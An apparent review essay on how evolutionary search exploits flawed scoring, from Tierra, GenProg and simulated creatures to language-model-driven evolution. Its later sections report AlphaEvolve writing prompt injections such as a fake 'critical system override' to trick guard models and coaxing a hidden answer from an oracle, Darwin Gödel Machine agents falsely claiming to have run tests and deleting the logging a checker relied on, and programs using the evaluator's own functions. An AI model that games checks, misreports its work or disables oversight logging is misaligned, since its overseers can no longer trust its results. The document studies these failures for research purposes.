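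A weight bouncing on a spring, the textbook case, shows how steeply the error grows. If ω is the angular frequency of the bouncing and *h* is the length of a time step, Euler's method multiplies the weight's energy at every step by

1 + (ω*h*)²

when the energy should stay the same. If ω*h* is 0.01, the weight gains 0.01% per step, which is hard to notice. If the weight bounces 50 times as fast, ω*h* is 0.5 and it gains 25% per step.

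Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different bug. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw it into the air. Sims repaired these faults, and the simulator he published estimates its own error and adjusts its time step. The creatures then evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* mentions a video of the outtakes that shows "unexpected methods of cheating".

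Nick Cheney and colleagues ran into a related problem when they evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used shorter time steps for robots with more cells, on the assumption that they were less stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them long steps. Cells moved farther in each long step, so the lowest ones could sink into the ground before the simulator checked for a collision. The simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

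Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and adjusted how the simulator calculated the time step. Lehman and colleagues mention no later exploit in that system.

Taylor and Massey could not repair their commercial physics engine, so they filtered out the creatures that broke it. Some creatures moved so violently that numerical errors built up until their body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings for each creature, checked for impossible speeds, and stopped the simulation when either passed a limit. Other engines they had used also had weak points, and they expected any evolutionary system of this kind to need similar checks.

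### Programs that tampered with the test

The tool GenProg repairs faulty computer programs by evolving them. It produces altered versions of a program, and versions that pass more of the user's tests are likely to have more offspring. MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated it on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers correctly, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

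In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly earned perfect scores although they were clearly still broken. One program had deleted the files when it ran, and with the files missing, the scoring function gave perfect scores to that program and the others in the population.

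The deletion was probably an accident of mutation that broke the test for every program, though it looks more like sabotage than anything else in the collection. An exploit spreads when the program that carries it outscores its competitors, and this one gave its program little advantage because the competitors got perfect scores too.

GenProg also got round a limit on processor time by evolving programs that slept forever and so used none. According to Lehman and colleagues, changing the score or forbidding certain behaviours eventually led to programs that worked better in all of these cases.

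*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the repairs that researchers had reported for GenProg and two similar tools. Because of errors in the original experiments, most of the reported patches failed the tests they were said to have passed. The overwhelming majority of the accepted patches were wrong and had the same effect as a single edit that deletes some of the program's functionality. On a benchmark of 105 faults, GenProg had patches that passed the tests for 18 faults and correct patches for only two. Qi's team also built a tool that could only remove functionality, and it passed the tests for 27 faults and was correct for three.

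Unlike a collection of anecdotes, these figures measure how often an exploit occurs. For 16 of the 18 faults where GenProg satisfied the tests, it did not correctly repair the program. This rate applies only to one tool and one benchmark, and stricter tests would presumably have lowered it. Exploits can also go unnoticed for years, as these did because the original researchers had counted the patches as repairs.

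GenProg's creators now make a more modest claim for it. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that it mattered mainly as an existence proof that software can automatically generate useful patches for real faults, which even two correct patches are enough to show.

### A circuit that depended on its chip

Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on a real chip, so there was no simulator to exploit. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. He wanted a circuit that could distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations he had one that did so perfectly.

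The circuit worked only at the temperature of Thompson's laboratory and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that chip. Thompson then disabled the elements that were not connected to the main circuit, expecting no effect, but performance got worse. The disconnected elements had apparently been influencing the rest through some kind of electromagnetic coupling, which a human designer would not have thought of using.

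Lehman and colleagues class the circuit as a valid solution, and it did what Thompson had asked on the chip where it evolved. Someone who wanted a design for other chips would call it a loophole exploit. Sims's swimmers used effects that existed only in the simulator, while Thompson's circuit used physical effects that engineers normally ignore.

The collection doesn't describe a fix. Testing each circuit on several chips at several temperatures would select against dependence on a particular chip or temperature, but circuits might still evolve to depend on something all the test conditions share.

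### Whether the fixes held

A simple fix can be enough when an exploit relies on a single pattern. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved small neural networks that had to learn, within their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could get everything right by eating every second object. Randomising the order solved the problem. Ofria also randomised his inputs, but his organisms could still benefit from being fast part of the time, so they evolved another form of the exploit.

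William Punch worked with a group of physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, which were scored using the physicists' own well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The software proposed putting all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists changed the model to prevent this, the software produced another result that scored very well but violated a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

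When researchers say that a fix held, they usually mean that they noticed no further exploit before moving on. GenProg's deleted functionality shows the risk of relying on that. Stories are also easier to tell once somebody has solved the problem, so the collection probably contains too few failed fixes, and it cannot contain exploits that nobody recognised.

### Why blind search finds flaws

When an experimenter writes the scoring rule, a program's score is the only thing about it that affects how many offspring it has. A creature that falls five metres gets the same number of offspring as one that walks five metres, because nothing in the software represents Sims's preference for walking.

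Evolutionary software also tries far more variants than a person would. Taylor and Massey ran populations of 300 creatures for up to 100 generations and kept the best fifth of each generation unchanged, so a long run tested about 24,000 different creatures. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one new creature in 10,000 happens to move in a way that sets off a bug. The probability that at least one of them does so during the run is

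1 − 0.9999^24,000 ≈ 0.91

A programmer who tried a few dozen movements by hand would almost certainly miss the bug. One creature that triggers such a bug is usually enough to start an exploit, because its high score gives it many offspring.

Search also tends to find whichever good solutions are most common among the possible designs. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved wheeled robots to drive towards a light. Many of the robots spun in loops that carried them towards it, instead of using a well-known design in which each of two light sensors drives the wheel on the opposite side. An extremely large share of the possible settings produced spinning, while only a tiny share gave the delicate balance that the classic design needed. Spinning was a legitimate solution, and it coped better with differences between individual robots. The same bias favours loopholes, because there are often many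 ways to trigger a flaw and few ways to do the intended task.

Finding these exploits requires no foresight, and some persist because evolution has none. A swimmer that pushes once would go further if it pushed again. But a mutation spreads only if it helps straight away, so a population can remain at one push when the steps towards a second bring no immediate gain.

A program can evolve to exploit a flaw without having any information about it. In 1997, students in a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held a contest between programs they had written to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that took the board as input and output the coordinates of its next move in a form that allowed extremely large numbers. It evolved to make an extremely distant move right at the start, and it won many games because the other programs enlarged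 their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. The network's only input was the board, so it had no information about its opponents' memory. The behavior evolved because networks that made distant moves won more often and therefore had more offspring.

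## Does digital evolution keep inventing new exploits, or does it run out?

Tierra went from its first parasites to cheaters in about a billion steps, but Ray wrote in *Evolution of Complexity* that after a long period of rich evolution it "inevitably enters" permanent stasis. Other researchers have tried to measure whether digital worlds keep producing anything new, and to work out what a world would need in order to do so.

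### Tierra's long runs

Ray's longest Tierra runs used settings that favoured neither short nor long programs. He made each organism's turn on the processor proportional to its program's length raised to a power. A power of 0 gives every organism an equal turn, which favours short programs. A power of 1 removes that advantage, and a power above 1 favours long programs.

With the power at 1, Ray ran Tierra for up to 2.86 billion steps, about two days on his larger machines. For the first 178 million to 1.44 billion steps, depending on the run, most genomes stayed between 80 and 90 instructions long. Then, within one or two million steps, genomes of 400 to 800 instructions took over. One or two lengths would dominate for a long time, until a chaotic period in which none did. At the most chaotic times, no organism produced offspring of its own length.

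Two communities died shortly after their dominant genome length rose from about 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray suspected that the cause was the mutation rate, which he had not lowered as the genomes grew. At Tierra's usual error rate, more than nine in ten of the ancestor's copies are exact. But a program of 1,000 instructions averages between 0.4 and one mistake per copy, so roughly a third to two thirds of its offspring contain an error. In one of the communities, the last organisms had only sterile offspring.

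When Ray favoured long programs, genomes usually grew steadily and then levelled off in the upper hundreds of instructions. In one run they grew past 23,000 with no apparent limit. Length alone doesn't show that the programs were doing anything new, even though this growth looks open-ended.

Settings that favoured short programs produced both the parasites and very efficient copying. Ray (1994), in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System*, reports that self-copying programs shrank overnight from 80 instructions to as few as 22, and the steps needed to make a copy fell from 839 to 146. Shortening alone would have cut the steps only to about 230, so the evolved programs also used fewer steps per instruction.

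Some programs became faster by becoming longer. Only one of the ten steps in the ancestor's loop does the copying, and the others mostly keep count and jump back to the start. In some descendants, the loop copied two or three instructions on each pass, so it used fewer counting and jumping steps per instruction copied. Programmers use the same trick, called loop unrolling.

Ray also compared four versions of Tierra's machine language. Evolution was gradual in two of them and came in bursts in the other two, where it went further. A pause is therefore weak evidence that a run has finished. Diversity also sometimes collapsed without any outside disturbance, often because parasites had evolved a way past the hosts' immunity and displaced everything else. Diversity then recovered as the parasites' descendants diverged.

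### Network Tierra

Ray thought that the richest evolution on Earth came with the change from single-celled to multicellular life, and he designed a new version of Tierra around that change. An organism could run several processors on one genome. Ray treated each processor as a cell, and processors that executed different parts of the genome as different cell types. He started with two cell types and would count the project a success if evolution produced more.

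The ancestor had two reproductive cells, each of which copied half of the genome, and eight sensory cells. Each sensory cell collected data about a different computer on the network. Together they picked the computer with the most processor time per organism, and the parent could send its offspring there.

*Network Tierra* (Ray, 1998) describes tests on about 150 computers in Japan, the United States and Europe. Tierra ran on each computer only when its owner was not using it, and slept for ten minutes after any key press. An organism that moved to a sleeping computer died. Ray also added an "apocalypse", which killed everything on a computer at random intervals, so that only lineages that moved could survive.

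In the early runs, the organisms always lost their sensory cells and became simpler, according to Ray's account in the news report *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment*. Ray (1998) explains that bugs had disabled the sensors. One bug gave every organism data on the same few computers and hid about 90% of the network. Ray (1998) reports in *Functional Sensory System* that the sensory tissue persisted indefinitely after he fixed the bugs in late 1997. The runs with the bugs were a useful control, because they showed that evolution removes a complex structure that brings no benefit.

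Genes then duplicated several times. One copy ran in the reproductive tissue and the other in the sensory tissue, and the two gradually diverged, as biologists think happened when complex genomes evolved. Later, the sensory tissue split into two groups of cells with different tasks, raising the number of cell types from two to three.

Ray called this a first indication that Network Tierra could produce the kind of increase he wanted. But it is one step, and he admitted that judging whether a difference between cells matters takes a lot of work on evolved machine code. He also thought digital evolution in general had "a very limited record of accomplishments", with genomes of at most several thousand bits.

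### Measuring novelty

In the 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed statistics of evolutionary activity, which track how long the parts of a system persist. The parts can be genes, whole genomes or anything else that offspring inherit. Each part has a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which the part is present.

Suppose a genotype earns one point for each step it is present. Genotype A is present from step 1 to step 10, B only at steps 3 and 4, and C from step 5 to step 10, so A ends with ten points, B with two and C with six. Some genotypes last by luck, so the researchers also run a "neutral shadow", a parallel population in which chance decides which individuals reproduce and which die. If no genotype in the shadow earns more than four points, B's two points could be luck, but C counts as a new adaptation once it passes four points at step 9.

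If nothing else passes four points after that, A and C still each earn a point at every step, so total activity keeps rising although evolution has stalled. The statistics therefore record new activity separately. In an open-ended system, new activity continues, and diversity or average activity keeps growing. In 1998 Bedau, Emile Snyder and Packard compared the fossil record with Echo, a simulated ecosystem designed by John Holland. Activity kept growing in the fossil record but not in Echo.

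Standish measured complexity instead, by asking how much of a genome matters to what the organism does. If ℓ is the length of program *x*, and ω(ℓ, *x*) is the number of programs of that length that behave as *x* does, its complexity in instructions is

C(*x*) = ℓ − log₃₂ ω(ℓ, *x*)

The base is 32 because Tierra has 32 instructions. If an 80-instruction program behaves the same whatever instructions fill 20 of its positions, there are 32²⁰ equivalent programs, and its complexity is 60. Adding more such positions lengthens the program without making it more complex.

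Two Tierran programs count as equivalent if they interact in the same way with other organisms, and Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, tested this by pitting organisms against each other in pairs. He did this for a run of 6 billion steps with the power at 1, and found 26 distinct types, of which these are examples:

| When the type arose (million steps) | Length | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
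| 0 (the ancestor) | 80 | 70 |
| 66 | 157 | 63 |
| 359 | 236 | 64 |
| 2,461 | 194 | 43 |
| 3,321 | 397 | 34 |
| 5,104 | 38 | 26 |

Genomes reached 526 instructions, but none of the 26 types was more complex than the ancestor. Every type that arose after two billion steps had a complexity below 44. Standish warns that the result depends on how one defines behaviour, and that complexity might accumulate only in much longer runs.

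In 2019, Emily Dolson and colleagues published MODES, a set of measures for four signs of open-endedness: whether a system keeps changing, whether the changes are new, whether its organisms become more complex, and whether they fill more ecological roles. They tried the measures on Avida and a simple mathematical model of fitness, and the results matched what researchers already knew about both.

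The MODES measures were meant to work across systems, but *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) objects that some of them only make sense in Avida. For example, MODES measures complexity by counting the instructions that an organism can't lose without harm, which is easy when a genome is a list of instructions and much harder when it is not.

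### What a system might need

In 2014, Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four conditions for open-ended evolution and built a world called Chromaria to test them. Organisms must meet some demanding minimum standard before they can reproduce. New organisms must create new ways of meeting that standard. Organisms, not the simulator, must decide where and how they interact with the world. The size and complexity of their bodies must have no limit in principle.

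Chromaria's creatures have coloured bodies and can reproduce only after settling in a place that matches their colours. Once settled, they become part of the landscape, so later creatures can match them instead. Versions of Chromaria that broke one of Soros and Stanley's proposed conditions for open-ended evolution produced less novelty. This is useful evidence, but it comes from one world that they designed around their own conditions.

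Tierra meets much of this list. Its organisms must copy themselves to leave offspring, the first hosts gave parasites a new way to copy themselves, and the organisms' own code determines whom they exploit. Tierra doesn't meet the condition on size, since memory and the mutation rate both limit how long a genome can be. But its populations with short genomes stopped producing novelty long before they reached either limit, so size is unlikely to be the whole reason they stopped.

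Taylor's 2015 list overlaps with theirs. His requirements are organisms that reproduce reliably, a practically unlimited range of possible organisms and interactions, the ability to produce more complex offspring, mutations that lead from any viable organism to others, and something that keeps driving evolution. In 2016 he and colleagues reported on a workshop in York, where participants separated what an open-ended system looks like from explanations of how it comes about and agreed that there is more than one kind of open-endedness. Packard and colleagues later distinguished four kinds: new kinds of organisms and interactions, major transitions such as the origin of multicellular bodies, improvements in the ability to evolve, and the evolution of meaning.

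*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) describes how Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues classify novelty by how much it changes our description of a system. A variation fits our existing model, an innovation requires us to change the model, and a transformation requires us to change the concepts we use to build it. A system is open-ended if it continually produces innovations and transformations. In Tierra, a genome with one altered instruction is a variation. The first parasite was an innovation, because it didn't fit a model in which every organism runs its own copying code. Tierra produced several innovations and then stopped producing new ones.

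### Why evolution stalls

The most common explanation for this stagnation is that the world is too simple, so organisms soon adapt to everything in it. Standish (1999), in *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra*, notes that Avida needs tasks from outside to keep evolution from stagnating, because its organisms do not interact directly. When Adami's group rewarded a series of tasks, complexity increased. But the experimenters' list of tasks is finite, as is the list of nine operations that parasites push Avida's hosts to evolve.

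Ray (1995) argues in *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* that the machine language and the environment fix in advance which programs can survive, and that no population will ever contain them all. Some of these programs can establish themselves only when certain others are already present. A population that stops producing new exploits is therefore more likely to be stuck, with no advantageous mutation within reach, than to have run out of possibilities.

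A second explanation is that organisms can affect each other in only a few ways. Taylor argues that programs in Tierra compete only for space. An organism creates new instructions from nothing when it copies itself, so it gains nothing by eating another organism and breaking it down. As a result, food chains can't form, and there is little pressure to evolve ways of protecting and repairing a body. He mentions the hypothesis that animals that ate other organisms set off the great diversification of life in the Cambrian period. The explanation is plausible, since most of Tierra's best-known novelty came from organisms exploiting each other. The obvious experiment was to make Tierra conserve instructions, as Ray had suggested, but in 1999 Taylor knew of nobody who had done it.

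Selection for small size explains part of the stalling. *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, which Standish called a small pilot study, tested this by making the length of a program's turn proportional to the program's length raised to a power, and varying that power from 0.9 to 1. At 0.95, a program that doubles in length needs about 3.5% more time to copy itself, whereas at 0 it would need twice as much time. Most runs lasted ten billion steps. Powers of 0.95 to 0.96 gave the most complexity, and one run produced an organism nearly twice as complex as the ancestor. But that organism appeared within the first 50 million steps, and from 4.1 billion steps onwards only simple organisms arose. In these runs, a mild penalty on length led to more complexity than a stronger penalty or none, but it did not keep evolution going.

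Evolving faster copying can also conflict with evolving new abilities. LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2016), in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, searched a billion random Avida genomes of 15 instructions and found 75 that could reproduce. Nearly all fell into two classes according to how they copied themselves. The class that was better at evolving faster copying was worse at evolving new abilities, even over 10,000 generations. What evolves in a digital world may therefore depend on the program that starts it, and Ray tried only one in his original Tierra.

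Scale probably matters too. The original Tierra held a few hundred organisms, and at the ancestor's copying speed its longest run amounts to only about 9,000 generations. In *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*, Ray agreed that digital evolution had not yet had enough time or space, but added that the digital medium might be poorer than chemistry. He was certain that a larger copy of the original Tierra would not escape stasis.

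Standish suggested a less obvious limit. Tierra takes its mutations from a short program that produces random-looking numbers, and such a program cannot add information to the system, so total complexity has a ceiling in principle. When he replaced it with a generator that draws on physical sources of randomness, complexity was somewhat higher, but he thought the difference unlikely to be statistically significant. Nothing suggests that Tierra had come near the ceiling. A language model that writes the mutations, as in recent work on programs for the game Core War, is another source of outside information.

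### Whether the measures are at fault

Some researchers doubt that the measures would detect open-ended evolution if it occurred. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of populations of language-model agents, argues that most definitions make researchers choose in advance what to count, while an open-ended system produces kinds of novelty that nobody foresaw. For example, a researcher who measured only genome length in Tierra would have seen the first parasite only as a drop from 80 instructions to 45.

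Standish thought he might have been measuring the wrong thing. He pointed out that individual organisms on Earth stayed about as complex as they had been for the first two billion years of life. Since the Cambrian there has been little clear evidence that they have become more complex, whereas ecosystems have become far more diverse. On this view, researchers should measure the complexity of Tierra's whole community, but he knew of no good theory for doing that.

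This argument weakens the evidence from measurements of single organisms, but it doesn't show that Tierra kept producing new exploits. Ray accepted that the community might have become more complex, and still reported that it ended in stasis. He read the code rather than relying on a fixed statistic, and he had recognised parasites and cheaters that he had not expected. He could be wrong, since he examined only a fraction of the genomes, but anyone who claims that new exploits kept appearing would need to show what he missed.

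Earth may also be a very unusual case to compare digital worlds with, because, as Standish notes, observers like us could only have evolved on a planet where complexity increased. We can't tell from this one example whether digital evolution stalls because of a defect in digital worlds or because evolution normally stalls.

### Recent claims of sustained novelty

*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) still describes most artificial evolutionary systems as plateauing in complexity. Hiroki Sayama's Hash Chemistry is one of the few that researchers claim do not plateau, and *Hash Chemistry* (2026) presents it as a minimal model of how evolution can increase complexity.

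In Sayama's Hash Chemistry, organisms are groups of particles. A hash function, which turns any data into a random-looking number, scores every possible group, whatever its size. With 1,000 kinds of particle, there are 1,000 possible groups of one, 500,500 of two and about 167 million of three, so there are always more large groups to try than small ones. In a 2024 version without the spatial layout, Sayama reported that replicating groups kept growing without any apparent limit.

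The hash function can score anything, which removes the ceiling imposed by a fixed list of tasks. But Standish's measurements of Tierra showed that greater size does not imply greater inventiveness. A group's score is unrelated to what it does to other groups, so a high-scoring group of fifty particles may have no way of living that a group of five lacks.

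## Do the same exploits appear when a language model writes the mutations?

In Tierra, Avida and the evolved robots, mutations were random. Researchers now also let language models write them. The model reads a program and proposes an edit, other software runs and scores the edited program, and high-scoring programs become the starting points for further edits. Selection still depends only on scores, so an exploit of a flawed test can spread as it did before, though the variants being tested are no longer random.

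### From bit flips to edits

In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model writes the mutations. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on 67 mathematical problems. The user gives the model advice and usually writes the evaluator, the software that scores each program.

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives a simple example in which the evolving program proposes centres for a set of circles. The evaluator rejects malformed answers, computes the radius the centres allow, and returns it as the score. Mathematicians still have to make sure the score reflects the mathematics they care about.

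Georgiev and colleagues stress that these mutations are not "random character flips". The difference matters most when two changes help only in combination. At Ray's error rates, any one bit of Tierra's ancestor flips in one of every 5,000 to 12,500 copies, so two particular bits flip in the same copy only once in 25 to 156 million. A language model can write both changes in one edit. The simulated swimmers that got stuck at a single push might have escaped if a model had written in a second push.

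A language model's edit takes far more compute than a bit flip, but the search needs fewer edits. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of samples from small models, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands from better ones. Some randomness still seems to help. Runs that used only the most capable models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used weaker ones, perhaps because the weaker models suggest different approaches.

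### The rules of Core War

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs called warriors fight inside one simulated memory. The memory is a ring of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. Warriors of up to 100 instructions start at random positions, at least 100 cells apart, and the simulator executes one instruction from each in turn. A warrior can start extra threads, which share its turns. A thread dies when it executes an instruction called DAT, and a warrior is out when its last thread dies.

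The memory is unprotected, so a warrior can read, execute or overwrite any cell, including its opponent's code. The basic attack is to write a DAT where an opponent's thread will run next. Players have long used three strategies. Bombers scatter DATs through the memory, replicators copy their own code to many places, and scanners look for the enemy before striking.

### The Digital Red Queen experiments

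The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, the idea that organisms must keep evolving just to hold their position against others that are evolving too. The hypothesis is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place.

A run begins with one warrior, and in the first round a language model writes and edits programs to beat it. Each round's champion joins the list of opponents and never changes again, so in the second round the opponents are the original warrior and the first champion. Kumar and colleagues did 96 runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior. They average some results over 1,920 rounds, which works out to 20 per run.

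Within a round, a method called MAP-Elites chooses the parents. It sorts programs into a grid by how many threads they start and how much memory they touch, keeps the best program in each square, and picks parents from the grid at random. A program therefore competes only with others that behave similarly, which keeps unusual programs available as parents. When the researchers merged the grid into a single square, the results got worse.

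The model, GPT-4.1 mini, receives a manual for the language, some example warriors and the program it has to improve. It does not see the program's score, so its edits draw on general knowledge of code rather than the result of the last battle.

The score of warrior *i* in a battle is

Σ (N / T) × (Aᵢ / Σⱼ Aⱼ)

where N is the number of warriors, T the number of steps (80,000), and A is 1 while a warrior is alive and 0 afterwards. The outer sum runs over all the steps. In a duel, if one warrior dies after 20,000 steps, it gets 0.25 and the survivor gets 0.25 plus 1.5, or 1.75. If both survive, each gets 1. The researchers average this over 20 battles with different starting positions.

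The first experiment ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written warriors. A warrior the model wrote without evolution beat 1.7% of them on average. After 1,000 steps of evolution against each opponent, the evolved warriors together could beat or tie with 283 of the 294. But the average evolved warrior could beat or tie with only 27.9%, so most had adapted narrowly to the opponent they evolved against.

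Over many rounds, the champions became more general. The average champion could beat or tie a steadily growing share of 317 human-written warriors, and one champion chosen as an example beat 80% of them. Champions from separate runs also came to perform more alike against these warriors, although their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this with eyes, which evolved separately in mammals and insects.

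The convergence is weak. It shows up only when the researchers pool many runs, and their fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Champions also change less and less within a run, partly because each new champion is only one of a growing number of opponents. The champions got better at one fixed contest and became more alike, which doesn't look like open-ended evolution.

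### How this differs from Tierra's parasites

The best warriors tended to start many threads, because an opponent then has to stop every one. Among warriors with few threads, those that spread over more of the memory did better. One evolved program combined copying itself with bombing. These are all variations on strategies players already used. The model's instructions included several classic warriors, whereas the parasites in Tierra evolved without an example to copy.

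Tierra's parasites ran their host's copying code, so they needed the host alive. Core War's warriors benefit when an opponent dies, and they attack by overwriting its code, which Tierra's rules forbid. Kumar and colleagues report no warrior that lives off another's code, and their setup gives little reason to expect one. The search software decides which programs have descendants, and it counts only survival, so copying in memory is only a battle tactic. A warrior that ran its opponent's instructions would gain nothing unless it also outlived the opponent. Being short let Tierra's parasites breed faster than their hosts, but it gives a warrior no advantage by itself.

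The opponents also cannot evolve resistance as Tierra's hosts did, because each champion is frozen once its round ends. But playing against ten past champions instead of one led to 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The researchers suggest letting many agents evolve at once as a next step.

Bombing an opponent is part of the game, but some of the model's programs exploited a flaw in the simulator itself. They made numbers grow exponentially until they were astronomically large, and the researchers had to wrap the simulator in extra code to handle such cases.

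### Weak verifiers in AlphaEvolve

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the setup instead of solving the problem. It appeared in the first problem they tried. The task was to find a function that overlaps strongly with a copy of itself shifted by any distance up to one. The score is the smallest overlap divided by the square of the function's total size. Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411.

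The evaluator estimated the overlaps by numerical integration, which samples a function at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the gaps in the method and got an impossibly high score. For instance, if a function has tall spikes between the sampled points, the estimate of its total size comes out too small, and halving that estimate quadruples the score.

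The researchers noticed because the scores exceeded a proven limit, a check that not every problem offers. They say they would now allow only bounded functions made of flat steps of a fixed width. A computer can integrate these exactly, so there would be no gaps to exploit. They did not test this on the original problem, but the same restriction worked on several closely related ones, where AlphaEvolve improved the known bounds.

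A similar leak occurs when a function must be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks only a grid of points, because the function can be negative between them. Exact arithmetic is the most reliable fix, but it is slow. In one problem the researchers compared a fast, leaky verifier with a slow, exact one. In another, about how many spheres can touch a central sphere, they accepted an approximate answer only when its error was small enough for known theorems to guarantee an exact answer nearby. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in eleven dimensions under this rule, one more than the previous record.

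Describing the whole task in the prompt does not fix a score that measures only part of it. For a tiling puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the prompt asked for a method that works on a grid of any size, but the evaluator tested only perfect-square sizes. The resulting program was optimal on those sizes and inconsistent on others.

### When the test contains a language model

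Georgiev and colleagues also let AlphaEvolve write programs that call other language models. In one game, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It earned 1,000 units for a correct answer and lost 10 for each question it put to an "oracle", a cheap language model that knew the function and had been told never to reveal it. After a while the programs used phrasings that made the oracle reveal the function, as in a reply that began "Deciding whether the function 1/(x+6) is periodic". From then on, the best programs were the ones that tricked the oracle fastest.

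The researchers restricted the oracle to "yes" or "no" and treated any other reply as "yes". That stopped the leak, but the cheap model often gave wrong answers, and the final programs were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

Their other game was a logic puzzle in which three doors hide $0, $100 and $110, and three guards answer yes-or-no questions. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one is truthful only about the first door. Cheap language models played the guards. Within minutes AlphaEvolve found a strategy that wins $110 every time if the guards follow their rules, but it earned only $83 on average because the models made mistakes on questions of the form "if I were to ask you…, would you say yes?".

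Clearer wording raised this to $94. The model that wrote the edits then proposed a prompt injection, which is text that gets a language model to disregard its instructions, and wrote that "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". A question that claimed a system error and told the guard to answer truthfully earned $103, and one that announced a critical system override earned the full $110. The researchers report no fix.

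Avida's organisms had no plan to "play dead", but here the model wrote out a plan before the exploit existed. The plan may not faithfully describe what produced the edit, but the next edits did carry it out, and random changes to a question's wording would be very unlikely to produce a fake system override.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's own logs

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents by having them rewrite their own code. It started with one agent and made one new agent in each of 80 steps, favouring parents with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent's language model reads logs of the agent's test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into the agent's code, but the model itself stays the same. The share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

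The agents sometimes reported running a tool, such as a test, when they had not. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to evolve this fault away, using a check that detected false reports by reading the agent's own log. One agent removed the logging that the check relied on, so the check could no longer detect false reports. The researchers keep a traceable record of every change an agent makes to its code, and anyone who reads it can see a deletion like this.

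The researchers hid the checking code from the agents during self-modification, and saw more gaming when they left it visible. Even with the check hidden, an agent could still alter the logging, because the logging is part of the agent's own code, which it must be able to edit for the method to work. The researchers kept the parts that choose parents and store agents fixed, so the agent could not change them.

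### Cases from 2026

A language model keeps a cache of intermediate results for the text it has read, and when the cache is full, a rule determines what to discard. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) searched for such rules with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. Each program returned a list of entries to keep, but the evaluator did not check that the list was the permitted length, and evolution found a program that did no real work. The researchers added the check, corrected the evolved programs and ran them again.

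A second exploit of the same gap turned up at step 1,264 of a longer search, so they discarded that program and reported the one from step 1,073. They trace both failures partly to OpenEvolve, which marks the section of code that the model may change but neither enforces that limit nor mentions it in the standard prompt. They admit that with a single run they cannot tell a robust result from a lucky lineage.

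*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes an exploit in programs that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote for a cloud-scheduling task called CloudCast. One program inspected the chain of function calls that had launched it, searched for names such as "eval" and "runner", and used the functions it found to score its own candidate answers before choosing one. The researchers discovered this by reading the programs. Genuine programs never scored much above 0.01, while the exploits typically passed 0.015, so the researchers discarded every program that scored above 0.015.

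The cut-off is easy to apply, but it would also discard a real breakthrough and keep any exploit that scores modestly. What counts as an exploit also depends on the task. In AlphaEvolve's usual mode, programs are meant to try many candidates against the scoring function within a time limit. The CloudCast researchers, however, wanted an algorithm that works from the information provided.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a system meant to stop exploits from spreading to later programs. Vesper has a second agent read the code of each program that passes the test, and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. This catches exploits that the test score misses, but the second agent is a language model, and such judges can also be fooled. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary search over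 prompts that fooled its own evaluator. The researchers replaced the evaluator with a judge that compares candidates with one another.

### Faster, or only different?

Many of the new exploits have close relatives among the older ones.

| Flaw | Blind mutation | Edits by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical approximation | swimmers gained speed from errors in simulated physics | irregular functions got impossible scores |
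| A property the test fails to check | a sorting program returned an empty list | cache programs returned lists of the wrong length |
| Numbers too large for other software | a five-in-a-row player made opponents crash | warriors produced astronomically large integers |
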